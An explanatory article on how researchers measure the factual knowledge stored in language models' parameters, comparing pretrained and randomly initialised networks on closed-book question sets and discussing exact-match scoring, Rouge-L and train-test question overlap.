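# How much factual knowledge language models store in their parameters, and how much of it comes from pretraining

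## Closed-book questions, pretraining and random initialisation

A language model is a neural network that predicts missing or upcoming words in a text. Its predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. Large models have billions of them. After training, the model retains information from the training text only in the values of its weights, yet it can complete a sentence about where Dante was born without access to any document. Researchers use the term parametric knowledge for factual information stored in a model's weights rather than given in its input.

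Researchers measure how much factual knowledge a language model stores in its parameters by asking it questions without giving it any sources to consult. To find out how much of the score comes from pretraining, they put the same questions to an identical network that never trained on the pretraining text. The gap between the two scores is usually large, but it is harder to determine what it consists of.

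The idea of treating a language model as a store of facts dates from 2019. A conventional knowledge base holds facts as triples, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence), and filling one from text takes a chain of extraction programs whose errors add up. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) proposed querying a language model instead, with sentences such as "Dante was born in ...". They built a test of factual knowledge, LAMA, from such sentences and counted a model as knowing a fact if it filled the blank correctly. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) used ordinary questions instead of blanks. They tested T5, a family of Google models with 220 million to 11 billion parameters, and found that the larger models answered more questions correctly.

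### From random weights to an answer

T5, like nearly every model in this literature, is a transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step combines information from different positions in the text, then a small network transforms each vector separately. The model uses the final vector **h** to compute softmax(**Wh** + **b**), which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. **W**, **b** and the matrices inside the layers are all parameters.

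Random initialisation sets a model's parameters to random starting values. A randomly initialised network has the same architecture as the finished model but holds no information from any text, so it is a natural control for measuring how much knowledge comes from pretraining.

Pretraining then adjusts the parameters on a large body of general text. In next-word prediction, the model treats the probability of a text as a product,

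p(w₁, …, w_N) = ∏ₜ p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

and training raises the probability of each word that actually came next. In masked prediction, the training program hides part of a passage and the model has to restore it from the words on both sides. T5's version hides 15% of the tokens, in spans. Neither method needs human labels, because the text itself supplies the right answers.

Roberts and colleagues illustrate the process with the sentence "President Franklin D. Roosevelt was born in January 1882." T5 receives it with "D. Roosevelt was" and "in" removed and must fill them in. Here the date stays visible and the model has to supply the rest of the name. But the program picks new spans on each pass through the data, so another pass may remove the year, and the model then does better if its weights link the name to 1882.

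The next step, fine-tuning, is further training on examples of one task. Here each input is a question, such as "When was Franklin D. Roosevelt born?", and the target is the text of the answer, "1882". Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned on 10,000 batches of about 197,000 tokens each, and scores on held-out questions rose quickly and then levelled off. If the Roosevelt question is in the test and nothing like it was in the fine-tuning data, the model must have either learned the year in pretraining or guessed it.

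T5's pretraining combined unlabelled text with some supervised tasks, such as translation and reading comprehension. A version trained only on unlabelled text scored about the same, so the supervised tasks do not explain the results. The choice of words to hide during pretraining mattered much more. Scores rose substantially when Roberts and colleagues continued pretraining on Wikipedia sentences with one name or date hidden in each, a method known as salient span masking. When they hid random spans in the same sentences instead, they saw no significant improvement.

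### Closed book and open book, zero-shot and fine-tuned

In closed-book question answering, a model answers from the question alone. Roberts and colleagues compare this to an exam for which the student has to memorise the material beforehand. An open-book system may also search for relevant text. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) describes one in which a retriever picks a handful of 100-word passages from 21 million in Wikipedia, and a reader selects the answer from them. It scored 41.5% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, against 36.6% for the largest T5 with salient span masking. The open-book score depends on the quality of the search and the reading, so it gives little information about what the weights contain.

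Closed-book tests also differ in whether the model has been fine-tuned on question-answer pairs. In a zero-shot test, it has not. GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, answered 4.1% of Natural Questions correctly zero-shot, according to Petroni and colleagues, and its small version answered less than 1%. In *CCQA* (2021), Huber, Aghajanyan and colleagues tested the 220-million-parameter T5 both ways on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. It scored 5.49% zero-shot and 26.25% after fine-tuning, even though the zero-shot marking was more lenient and accepted a right answer with extra words around it.

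So fine-tuning brings out far more answers, at least in models of that generation. It also makes knowledge from pretraining harder to measure, because the fine-tuning pairs can contain test questions or their answers. *Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, 2023), a survey of factual probing, lists this overlap as a risk of any method that adapts the model before testing it.

### The three question sets

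Most closed-book measurements use the same three question sets, in versions that Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) prepared for *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* by removing the supporting documents.

| Set | Where the questions come from | Training | Development | Test | Example answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Google searches | 79,168 | 8,757 | 3,610 | Zone Improvement Plan (the "zip" in zip code) |
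| TriviaQA | Trivia and quiz-league websites | 78,785 | 8,837 | 11,313 | Ozcot (L. Frank Baum's home in Hollywood) |
| WebQuestions | Google's search suggestions | 3,417 | 361 | 2,032 | William P. Hobby Airport (the closer one to downtown Houston) |

The original *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) is much larger, with 307,373 training questions, 7,830 for development and 7,842 for testing. The questions are queries of eight or more words that several people had typed into Google. An annotator saw each one with a Wikipedia page from the top five results, and marked a passage containing the answer and, where possible, a short answer. Only 36% of the examples have a short or yes/no answer. Lee and colleagues kept only the questions with a short answer of at most five tokens. Because the official test answers are secret, they took their 3,610 test questions from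 the original development set.

Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) gathered the questions in TriviaQA from 14 websites. Their main set has 95,956 question-answer pairs, each with documents that contain the answer. Closed-book work uses the unfiltered set of 110,495. WebQuestions has only 5,810 questions, and its answers are entries in Freebase, a database of people, places and things.

These sets test slightly different things. People who type a query into Google mostly don't know the answer, whereas quiz writers do, and they put many hints in the question. One TriviaQA question asks who became president of the Mormons in 1844, organised their settlement in Utah and founded Salt Lake City. The last clue is enough on its own, as Joshi and colleagues point out, so a model can correctly answer Brigham Young with only one of the three facts.

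The reference answers have faults too. Four experts reviewed a sample of the short answers in Natural Questions and judged 51% plainly correct, 33% correct but debatable, and 16% wrong.

### Exact match and its errors

The usual score on all three sets is exact match, the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer, ignoring capitalisation, punctuation and articles. The rule comes from *SQuAD* (2016), a reading test in which people find answers in a paragraph. It is strict even on that test. When *SQuAD* scored one annotator's answers against the others', humans reached only 77.0%, mostly because answers differed in inessential words, as with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough".

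Exact match probably underestimates closed-book models more than models that can copy wording from a document. Roberts and colleagues reviewed by hand 150 Natural Questions answers that exact match had marked wrong. Twenty differed from the reference only in phrasing, such as "April 15" for "April 15th". Another 20 were correct answers that the annotators had not listed. For example, "Kennedy Space Center" was marked wrong as the place where the US launches space shuttles because the reference answer was "florida". A further 17 questions (16 in an early version of the paper) had no definite answer without a date or a source article. The remaining 93 answers, or 62%, were actually wrong.

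From this they re-estimated the model's score at 57.8 instead of 36.6. Exact match had rejected 63.4 of every 100 answers, and if 40 in 150 of those were actually right, the score rises by about 17 points, to about 53.5. Dropping the unanswerable questions reduces the total from 100 to about 93, and 53.5 out of 93 is between 57 and 58 percent. With a sample of 150, the margin of error is about five points either way. The judges had also fine-tuned the model, though they published their individual verdicts.

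The 57.8 is for the open-domain variant of Natural Questions, in which the model gives one answer and scores if it matches any annotator's. Roberts and colleagues also ran a harder variant, closer to the official one, in which the model has to list the full set of answers from at least one annotator (all four Beatles, for example). The same model scored 36.2 on that variant. That score is easy to confuse with the 36.6, but the hand check does not apply to the 36.2.

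Later work also found that automatic marking undercounts correct answers. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition Systems Analyses and Lessons Learned* reports that human graders found automatic marking often rejected correct answers to Natural Questions. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) reached the same conclusion for reading tests by comparing exact match with a language model acting as judge. The largest undercount is in *Inside-Out* (2025), which studied about 315,000 candidate answers. Exact match accepted 669. A model judge accepted 2,887 more, and when the researchers checked 135 of those by hand, 129 were correct. By these figures, exact match caught about a fifth of the correct answers, although the pool had many wordings of the same answer, which makes exact match miss more than usual.

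Recent benchmarks have largely switched to using language models to grade answers. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), the model's grades matched those of human graders on 90 to 93% of answers from four frontier models. In *ListQA* (2026), they matched on 92.8% of 3,313 list items. Exact match still matters here because the comparisons with randomly initialised networks mostly use it.

### The pretraining gain

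Let P be the score of a pretrained model after fine-tuning, and R the score of the same architecture trained on the same question-answer pairs from random initialisation. Roberts and colleagues measured only P. They did pretrain one T5 "from scratch" on Wikipedia, with dramatically worse results, but that network still went through pretraining before it met a question, so it gives no value for R. Huber and colleagues measured both. For the 220-million-parameter T5 on TriviaQA, P was 26.25 and R was 0.32. There are three ways to express the gain:

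- the difference in points, P − R = 25.93;
- the ratio, P / R ≈ 82;
- the share of the pretrained score, (P − R) / P ≈ 98.8%.

The ratio is very sensitive to a few lucky answers. On a test of 11,313 questions, the randomly initialised network's 0.32% is about 36 right answers. Another 36 by luck would have halved the ratio to 41, but would have reduced the difference by only a third of a percentage point and left the share at 97.6%. The difference, which is what "pretraining gain" means without further qualification, is steadier, but it depends on how strict the marking is. Exact match rejects some correct answers, and the randomly initialised network gives very few to reject, so exact match probably understates the difference.

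The 98.8% share of right answers attributed to pretraining reflects language skills as well as stored facts, because pretraining also taught the model what the words in a question mean, what kind of answer "when" calls for and how to spell a name. Petroni and colleagues and Roberts and colleagues both describe pretraining as a source of linguistic as well as factual knowledge. If a network handled English perfectly but held no facts, it would score close to zero, and subtracting its score from the pretrained model's would isolate something close to stored fact. A network that could not process English at all would also score close to zero, but subtracting its score would leave a mixture of factual and linguistic knowledge. A real randomly initialised network, whose only English is some 79,000 short questions, is probably much nearer to the second case.

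Language skill also helps a model guess answers (an Italian-sounding name suggests an Italian birthplace) and recognise reworded training questions. P − R therefore includes some correct answers of both kinds, even though the model never stored those facts during pretraining.

The training settings may also have lowered the random-start score. Huber and colleagues used mostly default settings and did not search for better ones. Settings that suit a light adjustment of a pretrained model may suit a random start badly, so a better-tuned baseline might have scored somewhat higher. The network did not lack repetition, since 20,000 updates of 256 questions amount to about 65 passes through the TriviaQA training set.

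## The same networks with and without pretraining

Huber and colleagues made the most direct comparison of randomly initialised and pretrained networks, but their main subject was CCQA, a dataset of about 130 million question-answer pairs from web pages whose owners had labelled the questions and answers for search engines. They tested whether extra pretraining on CCQA helps a model answer questions, and included the randomly initialised networks as a baseline.

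Huber and colleagues fine-tuned three networks on the same question-answer pairs, starting each from random weights and also from the published pretrained weights. The networks were T5-small, with about 60 million parameters; T5-base, with about 220 million; and BART-large, a Facebook model with about 400 million. BART-large was pretrained to restore passages in which a program had masked words and shuffled sentences. The table gives exact match on the test questions and the three ways of expressing the pretraining gain.

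| Question set | Network | Random start | Pretrained | Gain in points | Ratio | Share of pretrained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | BART-large | 0.71 | 28.67 | 27.96 | 40 | 97.5% |
| TriviaQA | T5-small | 0.44 | 21.02 | 20.58 | 48 | 97.9% |
| TriviaQA | T5-base | 0.32 | 26.25 | 25.93 | 82 | 98.8% |
| Natural Questions | BART-large | 0.75 | 23.79 | 23.04 | 32 | 96.8% |
| Natural Questions | T5-small | 0.54 | 21.16 | 20.62 | 39 | 97.4% |
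| Natural Questions | T5-base | 0.38 | 23.04 | 22.66 | 61 | 98.4% |

None of the networks that started from random weights reached 1% accuracy. BART-large correctly answered about 80 of the 11,313 test questions in TriviaQA without pretraining and about 3,240 with it.

Pretrained T5-base beat pretrained T5-small by five points on TriviaQA and two on Natural Questions. When both were trained from random weights, T5-base scored slightly lower than T5-small on both datasets. The gap on TriviaQA was only about 14 questions, so it may be chance, but there is no sign that the extra parameters helped without pretraining.

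The ratios are the least reliable column. On TriviaQA, the ratio for T5-base is twice that for BART-large, yet BART-large gained more points from pretraining. The ratio is P/R, where P is the score with pretraining and R is the score without it. When R is close to zero, a small change in R changes the ratio a lot, and when R is zero the ratio is undefined. The rate of change is −P/R², which for T5-base on Natural Questions is about −160 per point of R.

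Sampling error makes this worse. When right answers are rare, a count of k typically varies by about √k from one sample of questions to another. The randomly initialised T5-base got about 14 Natural Questions answers right, so its typical error is nearly 4, or more than a quarter of its score. The pretrained T5-base got about 830 right, and its typical error is 25, or 3%. The 95% range is therefore about 35 to 110 for the ratio of the two scores, and 22.7 ± 1.4 points for the gain.

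### Without fine-tuning

Huber and colleagues also tested the networks zero-shot. For this test they used a more lenient measure they called answer-level recall, which counted an output as correct if it contained the reference answer as an unbroken run of tokens.

| Network | TriviaQA, random weights | TriviaQA, pretrained | Natural Questions, random weights | Natural Questions, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
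| BART-large | 0.04 | 4.91 | 0.11 | 1.93 |
| T5-small | 0.05 | 5.06 | 0.11 | 1.74 |
| T5-base | 0.04 | 5.49 | 0.11 | 2.02 |

Here the networks with random weights had no training at all, so their output is noise. All three scored 0.11% on Natural Questions, or about four correct answers each. Three different architectures are unlikely to get the same score by luck, so a quirk in how the answers were marked is a more plausible explanation.

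The zero-shot gain is about 5 points on TriviaQA and 2 on Natural Questions, compared with more than 20 after fine-tuning. One advantage of measuring knowledge from pretraining this way is that no fine-tuning pairs could have supplied the answers. But the zero-shot gain probably misses most of the knowledge stored in the models, because T5 learned to fill gaps in passages and a bare question has no gap to fill.

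Each pretrained network scored higher without fine-tuning than the same architecture did after fine-tuning from random weights. For T5-base on TriviaQA, the scores were 5.49 and 0.32. The zero-shot marking was more lenient, but that probably explains little of the difference, because a fine-tuned network has learned to give short answers and so produces few long outputs that could contain a correct answer.

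The extra pretraining on CCQA raised T5-base's zero-shot score on TriviaQA from 5.49 to 7.15, but lowered its score after fine-tuning from 26.25 to 22.69. The scores on Natural Questions changed in the same directions. One explanation is that CCQA's question-answer pairs mainly taught the model how to respond to a question, which fine-tuning teaches anyway.

### Long answers and Rouge-L

The gap looks much smaller on questions that call for a sentence or a paragraph. Huber and colleagues used three sets of such questions. One uses the long answers from Natural Questions, which are Wikipedia passages that annotators marked. ELI5 comes from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GooAQ pairs questions from Google's auto-complete feature with the answers that Google displays.

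Exact match is useless for paragraphs, so they used Rouge-L. This score depends on the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the model's answer and the reference answer, with gaps allowed. If the series has L words, the model's answer n words and the reference m words, then L/n is the precision and L/m is the recall. The usual version of the score combines the two as

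F = 2L / (n + m),

multiplied by 100.

Suppose the reference answer to "Why is the sky blue?" is the 13-word sentence "The sky is blue because air scatters blue light more than red light". A model gives the 14-word answer "The sky is blue because the sea reflects blue light up to the air". This is false, but it shares seven words with the reference in the same order ("the sky is blue because", then "blue light"), so it scores 2 × 7 / (14 + 13), or 52%. The answer "Air molecules deflect short wavelengths most strongly" is correct but scores only 10%, because the only word it shares with the reference is "air".

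An answer can get a higher Rouge-L score by repeating the question, using common words or explaining things in the usual phrasing. A network can learn to do all three from the fine-tuning answers without learning any facts that would help it answer a new question.

| Question set | Network | Random start, fine-tuned | Pretrained, fine-tuned | Gain in points | Share of pretrained score | Pretrained, no fine-tuning |
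|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, long answers | BART-large | 16.04 | 23.47 | 7.43 | 32% | 10.39 |
| Natural Questions, long answers | T5-small | 10.86 | 22.09 | 11.23 | 51% | 9.16 |
| Natural Questions, long answers | T5-base | 13.58 | 25.36 | 11.78 | 46% | 14.39 |
| ELI5 | BART-large | 14.37 | 16.96 | 2.59 | 15% | 11.88 |
| ELI5 | T5-small | 13.06 | 16.28 | 3.22 | 20% | 7.55 |
| ELI5 | T5-base | 12.72 | 16.58 | 3.86 | 23% | 12.27 |
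| GooAQ | BART-large | 16.21 | 35.67 | 19.46 | 55% | 14.67 |
| GooAQ | T5-small | 8.71 | 24.70 | 15.99 | 65% | 8.92 |
| GooAQ | T5-base | 7.93 | 29.36 | 21.43 | 73% | 14.99 |

Before any training, the randomly initialised networks scored between 0 and 1.5 on these sets. Fine-tuning alone raised their scores to between 8 and 16. On ELI5, they then outscored the pretrained networks that had no fine-tuning in all three architectures, but on TriviaQA they scored far lower. The likely reason is that fine-tuning on ELI5 teaches a network the length and style of a forum answer, which raises its Rouge-L score whether or not the content is right.

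Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, found that Rouge-L scores on ELI5 depend little on an answer's content. Unrelated answers picked at random from the training set scored 16.2 on the validation questions, and repeating the question five times scored 20.0. Two published systems that look up documents before answering scored 16.1 and 18.5.

The longest human answer to each question had a Rouge-L score of only 21.2 against the other human answers, while Krishna and colleagues' own system scored 24.4. But when volunteers saw the system's answers beside the human ones, they preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%. Krishna and colleagues concluded that Rouge-L is not a meaningful way to evaluate long answers. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) repeats that conclusion, though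 it notes that Krishna and colleagues examined no other automatic metric.

On this scale, only five points separate an irrelevant answer from the longest human one, so BART-large's 2.6-point gain on ELI5 is less trivial than it looks. The two studies' scores are not exactly comparable, though. Pretrained T5-base scored 16.58 for Huber and colleagues and 19.1 in the version of ELI5 that Krishna and colleagues used, which counts the best match among several human answers. Either way, the 15% share for BART-large on ELI5 cannot mean that pretraining supplied only 15% of the facts in its answers. The short-answer sets are much better evidence about facts, because a fluent wrong answer scores zero on them.

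### How fair the comparison was

Over the 20,000 fine-tuning updates, a network starting from random weights trained on the same questions many times, but on very little English. The whole Natural Questions training set has about 800,000 words, assuming about ten words a question.

The mostly default settings probably favoured the pretrained networks. A network starting from random weights might need a different learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), stronger protection against rote memorisation, or more updates. However, Huber and colleagues kept the saved version of each fine-tuned model that did best on the evaluation metric. When every version scores close to zero, the best score is partly luck, so this choice may have raised the random-start scores slightly.

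A better-tuned random-start network would probably score higher. Some test questions are close copies of training questions, so a network could score well above 1% just by memorising its training pairs and recognising the questions when they are reworded. The random-start networks did not do this. They may have failed to memorise the pairs, or memorised them but failed to recognise the reworded questions. Their scores on the training questions would show which happened, but the published results give only test scores.

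Better tuning would change the conclusion only if it raised the random-start scores a great deal. If BART-large's random-start score on TriviaQA rose tenfold, to 7.1%, the ratio of pretrained to random-start scores would fall from 40 to 4, but pretraining would still add 21.6 points, or 75% of the pretrained score. To halve the gain, the random-start score would have to reach 14.7%, about twenty times its actual value.

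The pretrained scores are a larger source of uncertainty for the gain in points. Huber and colleagues give one score for each setting, with no repeats from different random seeds and no error bars. They do quote results that other groups got with the same pretrained models:

| Model and question set | Huber and colleagues | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| T5-base, TriviaQA | 26.25 | 23.63 |
| T5-base, Natural Questions | 23.04 | 25.94 |
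| BART-large, Natural Questions | 23.79 | 26.50 |

The T5 figures in the last column are from Roberts and colleagues. The differences range from 2.6 to 2.9 points and go in both directions. Each is several times larger than the score of the corresponding randomly initialized network, so the gain from pretraining is better described as 20 to 30 points than by an exact figure.

### Other networks that started from random weights

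No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated this experiment by fine-tuning the same architecture on the same closed-book questions, once from random weights and once from pretrained weights. In the closest recent work, *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of up to 1 billion parameters on English Wikipedia and included a randomly initialised copy of the largest as a baseline.

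They tested the models on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, without fine-tuning. They rewrote each question as an unfinished statement, such as "Funny or Die Presents airs on the TV network", because the models had been trained only to continue text. The trained models scored 7.4% overall, and 66% on questions whose subject and answer often appear together in Wikipedia. Neither they nor the baseline had been fine-tuned on questions, so the comparison resembles the zero-shot one in CCQA and does not show what a randomly initialized model could learn from question-answer pairs.

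Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, made an older comparison using missing words instead of questions. They removed the answers to *SQuAD* questions from their Wikipedia passages and had BART-large restore them. It restored 2.2% with pretrained weights and 0.0% with random weights. An answer counted as correct only if the words after the gap, up to ten of them, were also right.

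Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the pretrained model on the *SQuAD* questions without the passages, and it answered only 1.5% of the test questions correctly. They did not test a randomly initialized model on these questions, but pretraining could not have added more than 1.5 points, because a score cannot fall below zero. The gain of more than 20 points on TriviaQA and Natural Questions therefore does not carry over to every set of factual questions.

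A network with random initial weights can answer questions well when its training data contain the facts needed to answer them. *Sequence-to-Sequence Knowledge Graph Completion and Question Answering* (2022) describes KGT5, which has the architecture of T5-small but starts from random weights. KGT5 was first trained on facts from a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them, written as short strings. For example, given "predict tail: barack obama | born in", it had to produce "united states". It was then fine-tuned on questions.

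The researchers compared KGT5 with T5-small pretrained on ordinary text, using WebQuestionsSP, a version of WebQuestions for which they had only 2,998 training questions. T5-small answered 31.3% correctly. KGT5 answered 50.5% after training on half of the graph and 56.1% after training on all of it. The 50.5% includes some help from a step that looks up candidate answers in the graph, and without that step KGT5 scored 47.2%, 16 points above T5-small.

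The comparison favours KGT5, because the researchers chose a graph that covers the questions. They also did not train a randomly initialised network on the questions alone, so R cannot be calculated from their results. But the results rule out one explanation of the scores in CCQA, that this architecture cannot learn to answer questions unless it starts from pretrained weights. KGT5 also handled questions in ordinary English after training on about 3,000 of them, along with the names in the graph, so a network may not need to train on billions of words first, at least for simple questions.

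KGT5 was also trained for much longer. Even on the smaller graphs, its first stage took about 500,000 updates, 25 times as many as Huber and colleagues allowed, and training stopped only when accuracy on held-out data had levelled off. This makes it more likely that the randomly initialized models in CCQA had not reached their best scores, although more passes through the same 79,000 pairs would not have given them any new facts.

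The amount of question-answer data also matters. In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) used about 18 million templates based on real users' requests to convert ordinary pretraining documents into billions of synthetic instructions and answers. They then pretrained a language model from scratch on these pairs alone. As with the random start in CCQA, the network begins with random weights and learns only from prompts and answers. But the pairs carry the content of the original documents, so they give the network much of what it would otherwise have learned from running text. The random-start scores in CCQA are therefore specific to a training set of about 79,000 short pairs and do not set a limit on what a network can learn from questions and answers.

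## What the question-answering training set supplies

Question-answer pairs also carry facts. Natural Questions includes the training question "who played pink in the movie the wall", with the answer Bob Geldof, and the test question "who played pink in pink floyd the wall". Each fine-tuning update on the training question makes "Bob Geldof" a more likely output for those words, and usually for similar words too. A model can therefore answer the test question correctly even if Geldof never appeared in its pretraining data.

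Repeats like this are common because many people search for the same things and quiz writers reuse the same facts. None of the three question sets contains exact duplicates, but their makers split the question-answer pairs into training and test data at random, so one wording of a question can be used for training and another for testing.

### How much of the test repeats the training set

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) measured this overlap in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*. A program could count the repeated answers but would miss many reworded questions, so three experts checked 1,000 test questions from each set. For each test question, they read up to 50 training questions with the same or a similar answer and marked any that had the same meaning. A test question counted as new if no training question had a similar answer. Two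 people judged a sample of 100 questions and agreed on 93%.

The experts found a repeated question for 32.5% of the sample from Natural Questions, 33.6% from TriviaQA and 27.5% from WebQuestions. The share of test questions whose answer also appears in the training set was 63.6%, 71.7% and 57.9%. TriviaQA is highest partly because it accepts an average of 13.7 versions of each answer, against 1.2 for Natural Questions. Subtracting the repeated questions from the repeated answers divides each test set into three kinds of question:

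| Set | Repeated question | New question, answer in training set | New question, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 32.5% | 31.1% | 36.4% |
| TriviaQA | 33.6% | 38.1% | 28.3% |
| WebQuestions | 27.5% | 30.4% | 42.1% |

Most repeats are easy to spot. Of 100 that Lewis and colleagues examined, 81 differed from the training question by only a word or two, 14 took some skill at recognising paraphrases, and five were harder. In one of these five, the test question is which North Sea island St Aidan and St Cuthbert both lived on, and the training question is which English island has a monastery founded by Aidan and shares its name with a 1970s folk-rock band.

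Automatic checks can badly underestimate this overlap. Huber and colleagues searched for eight-word runs shared by the training and test questions, and reported an overlap of 4.9% for Natural Questions and 11.9% for TriviaQA. That method misses paraphrased pairs such as "who has scored more goals in the premier league" and "most goals scored by a premier league player".

### Scores on repeated and new questions

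Lewis and colleagues then scored several systems on each kind of question. They fine-tuned BART-large and got answers from the 11-billion-parameter T5 model with salient span masking from the researchers who had trained it. They also built two lookup programs that find the training question most similar to each test question and copy its answer.

One of these programs matches words using TF-IDF, a standard weighting scheme. In its usual form, a word w in a question gets the weight

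(number of times w occurs in the question) × log(N / n),

where N is the number of training questions and n is how many of them contain w. With 79,168 training questions, a word found in half of them gets a weight of about 0.7, and a word found in only ten gets about 9. Two questions therefore count as similar mainly when they share rare words. The other program, called dense, compares vectors that a pretrained network computes for the two questions, so it can match questions with few words in common.

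These are the exact-match scores on Natural Questions:

| System | All questions | Repeated question | New question, answer in training set | New question, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B with salient span masking | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART-large | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Dense lookup | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| TF-IDF lookup | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |

BART scored no better overall than the dense lookup, which can only copy answers from the training set. The dense lookup also beat BART on TriviaQA, by 28.9 to 26.7, and came within a point of it on WebQuestions.

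BART almost never gave a correct answer that was missing from the training set. Wang and colleagues saw the same thing on WebQuestions, where 604 of BART's 609 correct answers were also answers to training questions. Of all BART's answers on that test, 88.5% were training answers, compared with only 59.3% of the reference answers. Fine-tuning seems to have taught BART to choose from the answers it saw in training.

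The questions with new answers can sometimes be answered by a model that has text to read. RAG, a system that gives a BART model passages from Wikipedia, got 24.8% of these questions right, while BART alone got 0.8%.

### How many points come from repeated questions

A model's total score is the average of its scores on the three kinds of question, weighted by their shares of the test set. For BART on Natural Questions, the repeated questions contribute 0.325 × 67.6, or about 22 points. The table shows this calculation for each system, with sums taken before rounding.

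| System | Points from repeated questions | Points from new questions, answer in training set | Points from new questions, new answer | Sum | Measured total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B with salient span masking | 25.1 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 35.4 | 36.6 |
| BART-large | 22.0 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 25.4 | 26.5 |
| Dense lookup | 22.6 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 24.7 | 26.7 |
| TF-IDF lookup | 18.5 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 19.7 | 22.2 |

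So about 22 of BART's 26.5 points come from repeated questions, as do about 25 of T5-11B's 36.6. These are estimates because the share of repeated questions comes from a sample of 1,000 and has a margin of error of about three percentage points. All four sums fall short of the measured totals, so the true share is probably a little higher than 32.5%. A share of about 35% would account for most of the difference.

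T5-11B's score on new questions may also be slightly too high, because its fine-tuning data included the development questions, which Lewis and colleagues did not check for repeats.

*Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering* (Liu, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) sorted the test questions differently and reached a similar result. A program broke each test question into parts, such as its verb and the names in it, and compared them with the parts of the training questions. Four annotators then checked the results and, in Natural Questions, confirmed 837 repeated questions, 1,105 new combinations of familiar parts, and 597 questions with a name that appears in no training question.

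T5-11B scored 81.5% on the repeated questions, 17.5% on the new combinations and 12.6% on the questions with new names. BART scored 76.3%, 5.9% and 3.4%. The 837 repeated questions are only 23% of the test set, but they account for 67% of BART's correct answers and 52% of T5-11B's. Those are minimum figures, because another 1,071 questions went unclassified and may include more repeats.

A model may also know the answer to a repeated question from pretraining, so the 22 and 25 points do not all depend on the fine-tuning pairs. We can estimate how many do by assuming that a repeated question, without its copy in the training set, would be as hard as a new question whose answer is in that set. T5-11B would then get 22.2% of the repeated questions right instead of 77.2%, and its total score would fall from about 35% to about 17%. BART's would fall from about 25% to about 7%. The real drop might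 be smaller, since questions that many people ask tend to be about things that pretraining text often mentions.

Testing a model without fine-tuning removes this source of answers only if the pretraining text contains no copies of the test questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that reworded copies of benchmark questions were widespread in the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, even though its developers had tried hard to filter out duplicates. In controlled experiments, training on such copies raised accuracy on MuSR, a reasoning test, by up to 22 points, while scores on a control test stayed flat.

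### Why a random start scores lower than word matching

The TF-IDF lookup is not pretrained and uses only the training pairs, yet it scores 22.2% on Natural Questions and 23.5% on TriviaQA. When Huber and colleagues trained BART-large on such pairs from random weights, it scored under 1% on both. The pairs therefore contain enough information to score above 20% on both, but the randomly initialised network did not use it.

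The lookup program has two advantages over a network that starts from random weights. It stores every pair perfectly, whereas the network has to memorise the pairs through many small updates. Its programmers also built in the rule that questions sharing rare words probably mean the same thing. The network has to learn from the same pairs which differences in wording matter, for instance that replacing "pink floyd" with "movie" in the question about *The Wall* keeps its meaning, but replacing "played" with "directed" changes it.

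In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases: On Entity Representations, Storage Capacity, and Paraphrased Queries*, Heinzerling and Inui (2020) tested whether a network can memorise facts during training, rather than only recognise facts it learned in pretraining. They used RoBERTa-base, a masked-prediction model with about 125 million parameters, starting from either its pretrained weights or random ones. They trained both versions to fill in a missing name in each of millions of statements generated from Wikidata, a large public knowledge base. When every name was a single entry in the vocabulary, the randomly initialised network memorised 97% of 5 million statements, more than the pretrained one did. A network can therefore memorise facts without pretraining, given enough training.

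Heinzerling and Inui then tested whether the networks could recall a fact from different wording. They trained the networks on 100,000 statements of the form "S was born in O" and 100,000 of the form "S died in O". They included the second group so that a network could not succeed just by linking each person to one place. The pretrained network memorised 98% of the statements. Without further training, it recalled 95% of the birthplaces when the wording differed only by an ellipsis, 32% when the query was a question, and 20% when the query was "S is from O".

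The pretrained network needed only 5 to 50 examples for good recall on wordings fairly close to the original, and up to 500 on the least similar wording. The randomly initialised network performed much worse. It did adequately on the most similar wordings, but its accuracy on the least similar ones was as low as 1 to 4% even after 500 examples.

This suggests that the randomly initialised networks in CCQA had trouble recognising reworded questions, but that is probably only part of the explanation. About four in five repeated questions differ by only a word or two, and Heinzerling and Inui's network handled small changes without pretraining. If BART-large had memorised its training pairs equally well, it should have scored well above 1%, so it probably had not memorised them in the 20,000 updates that Huber and colleagues used.

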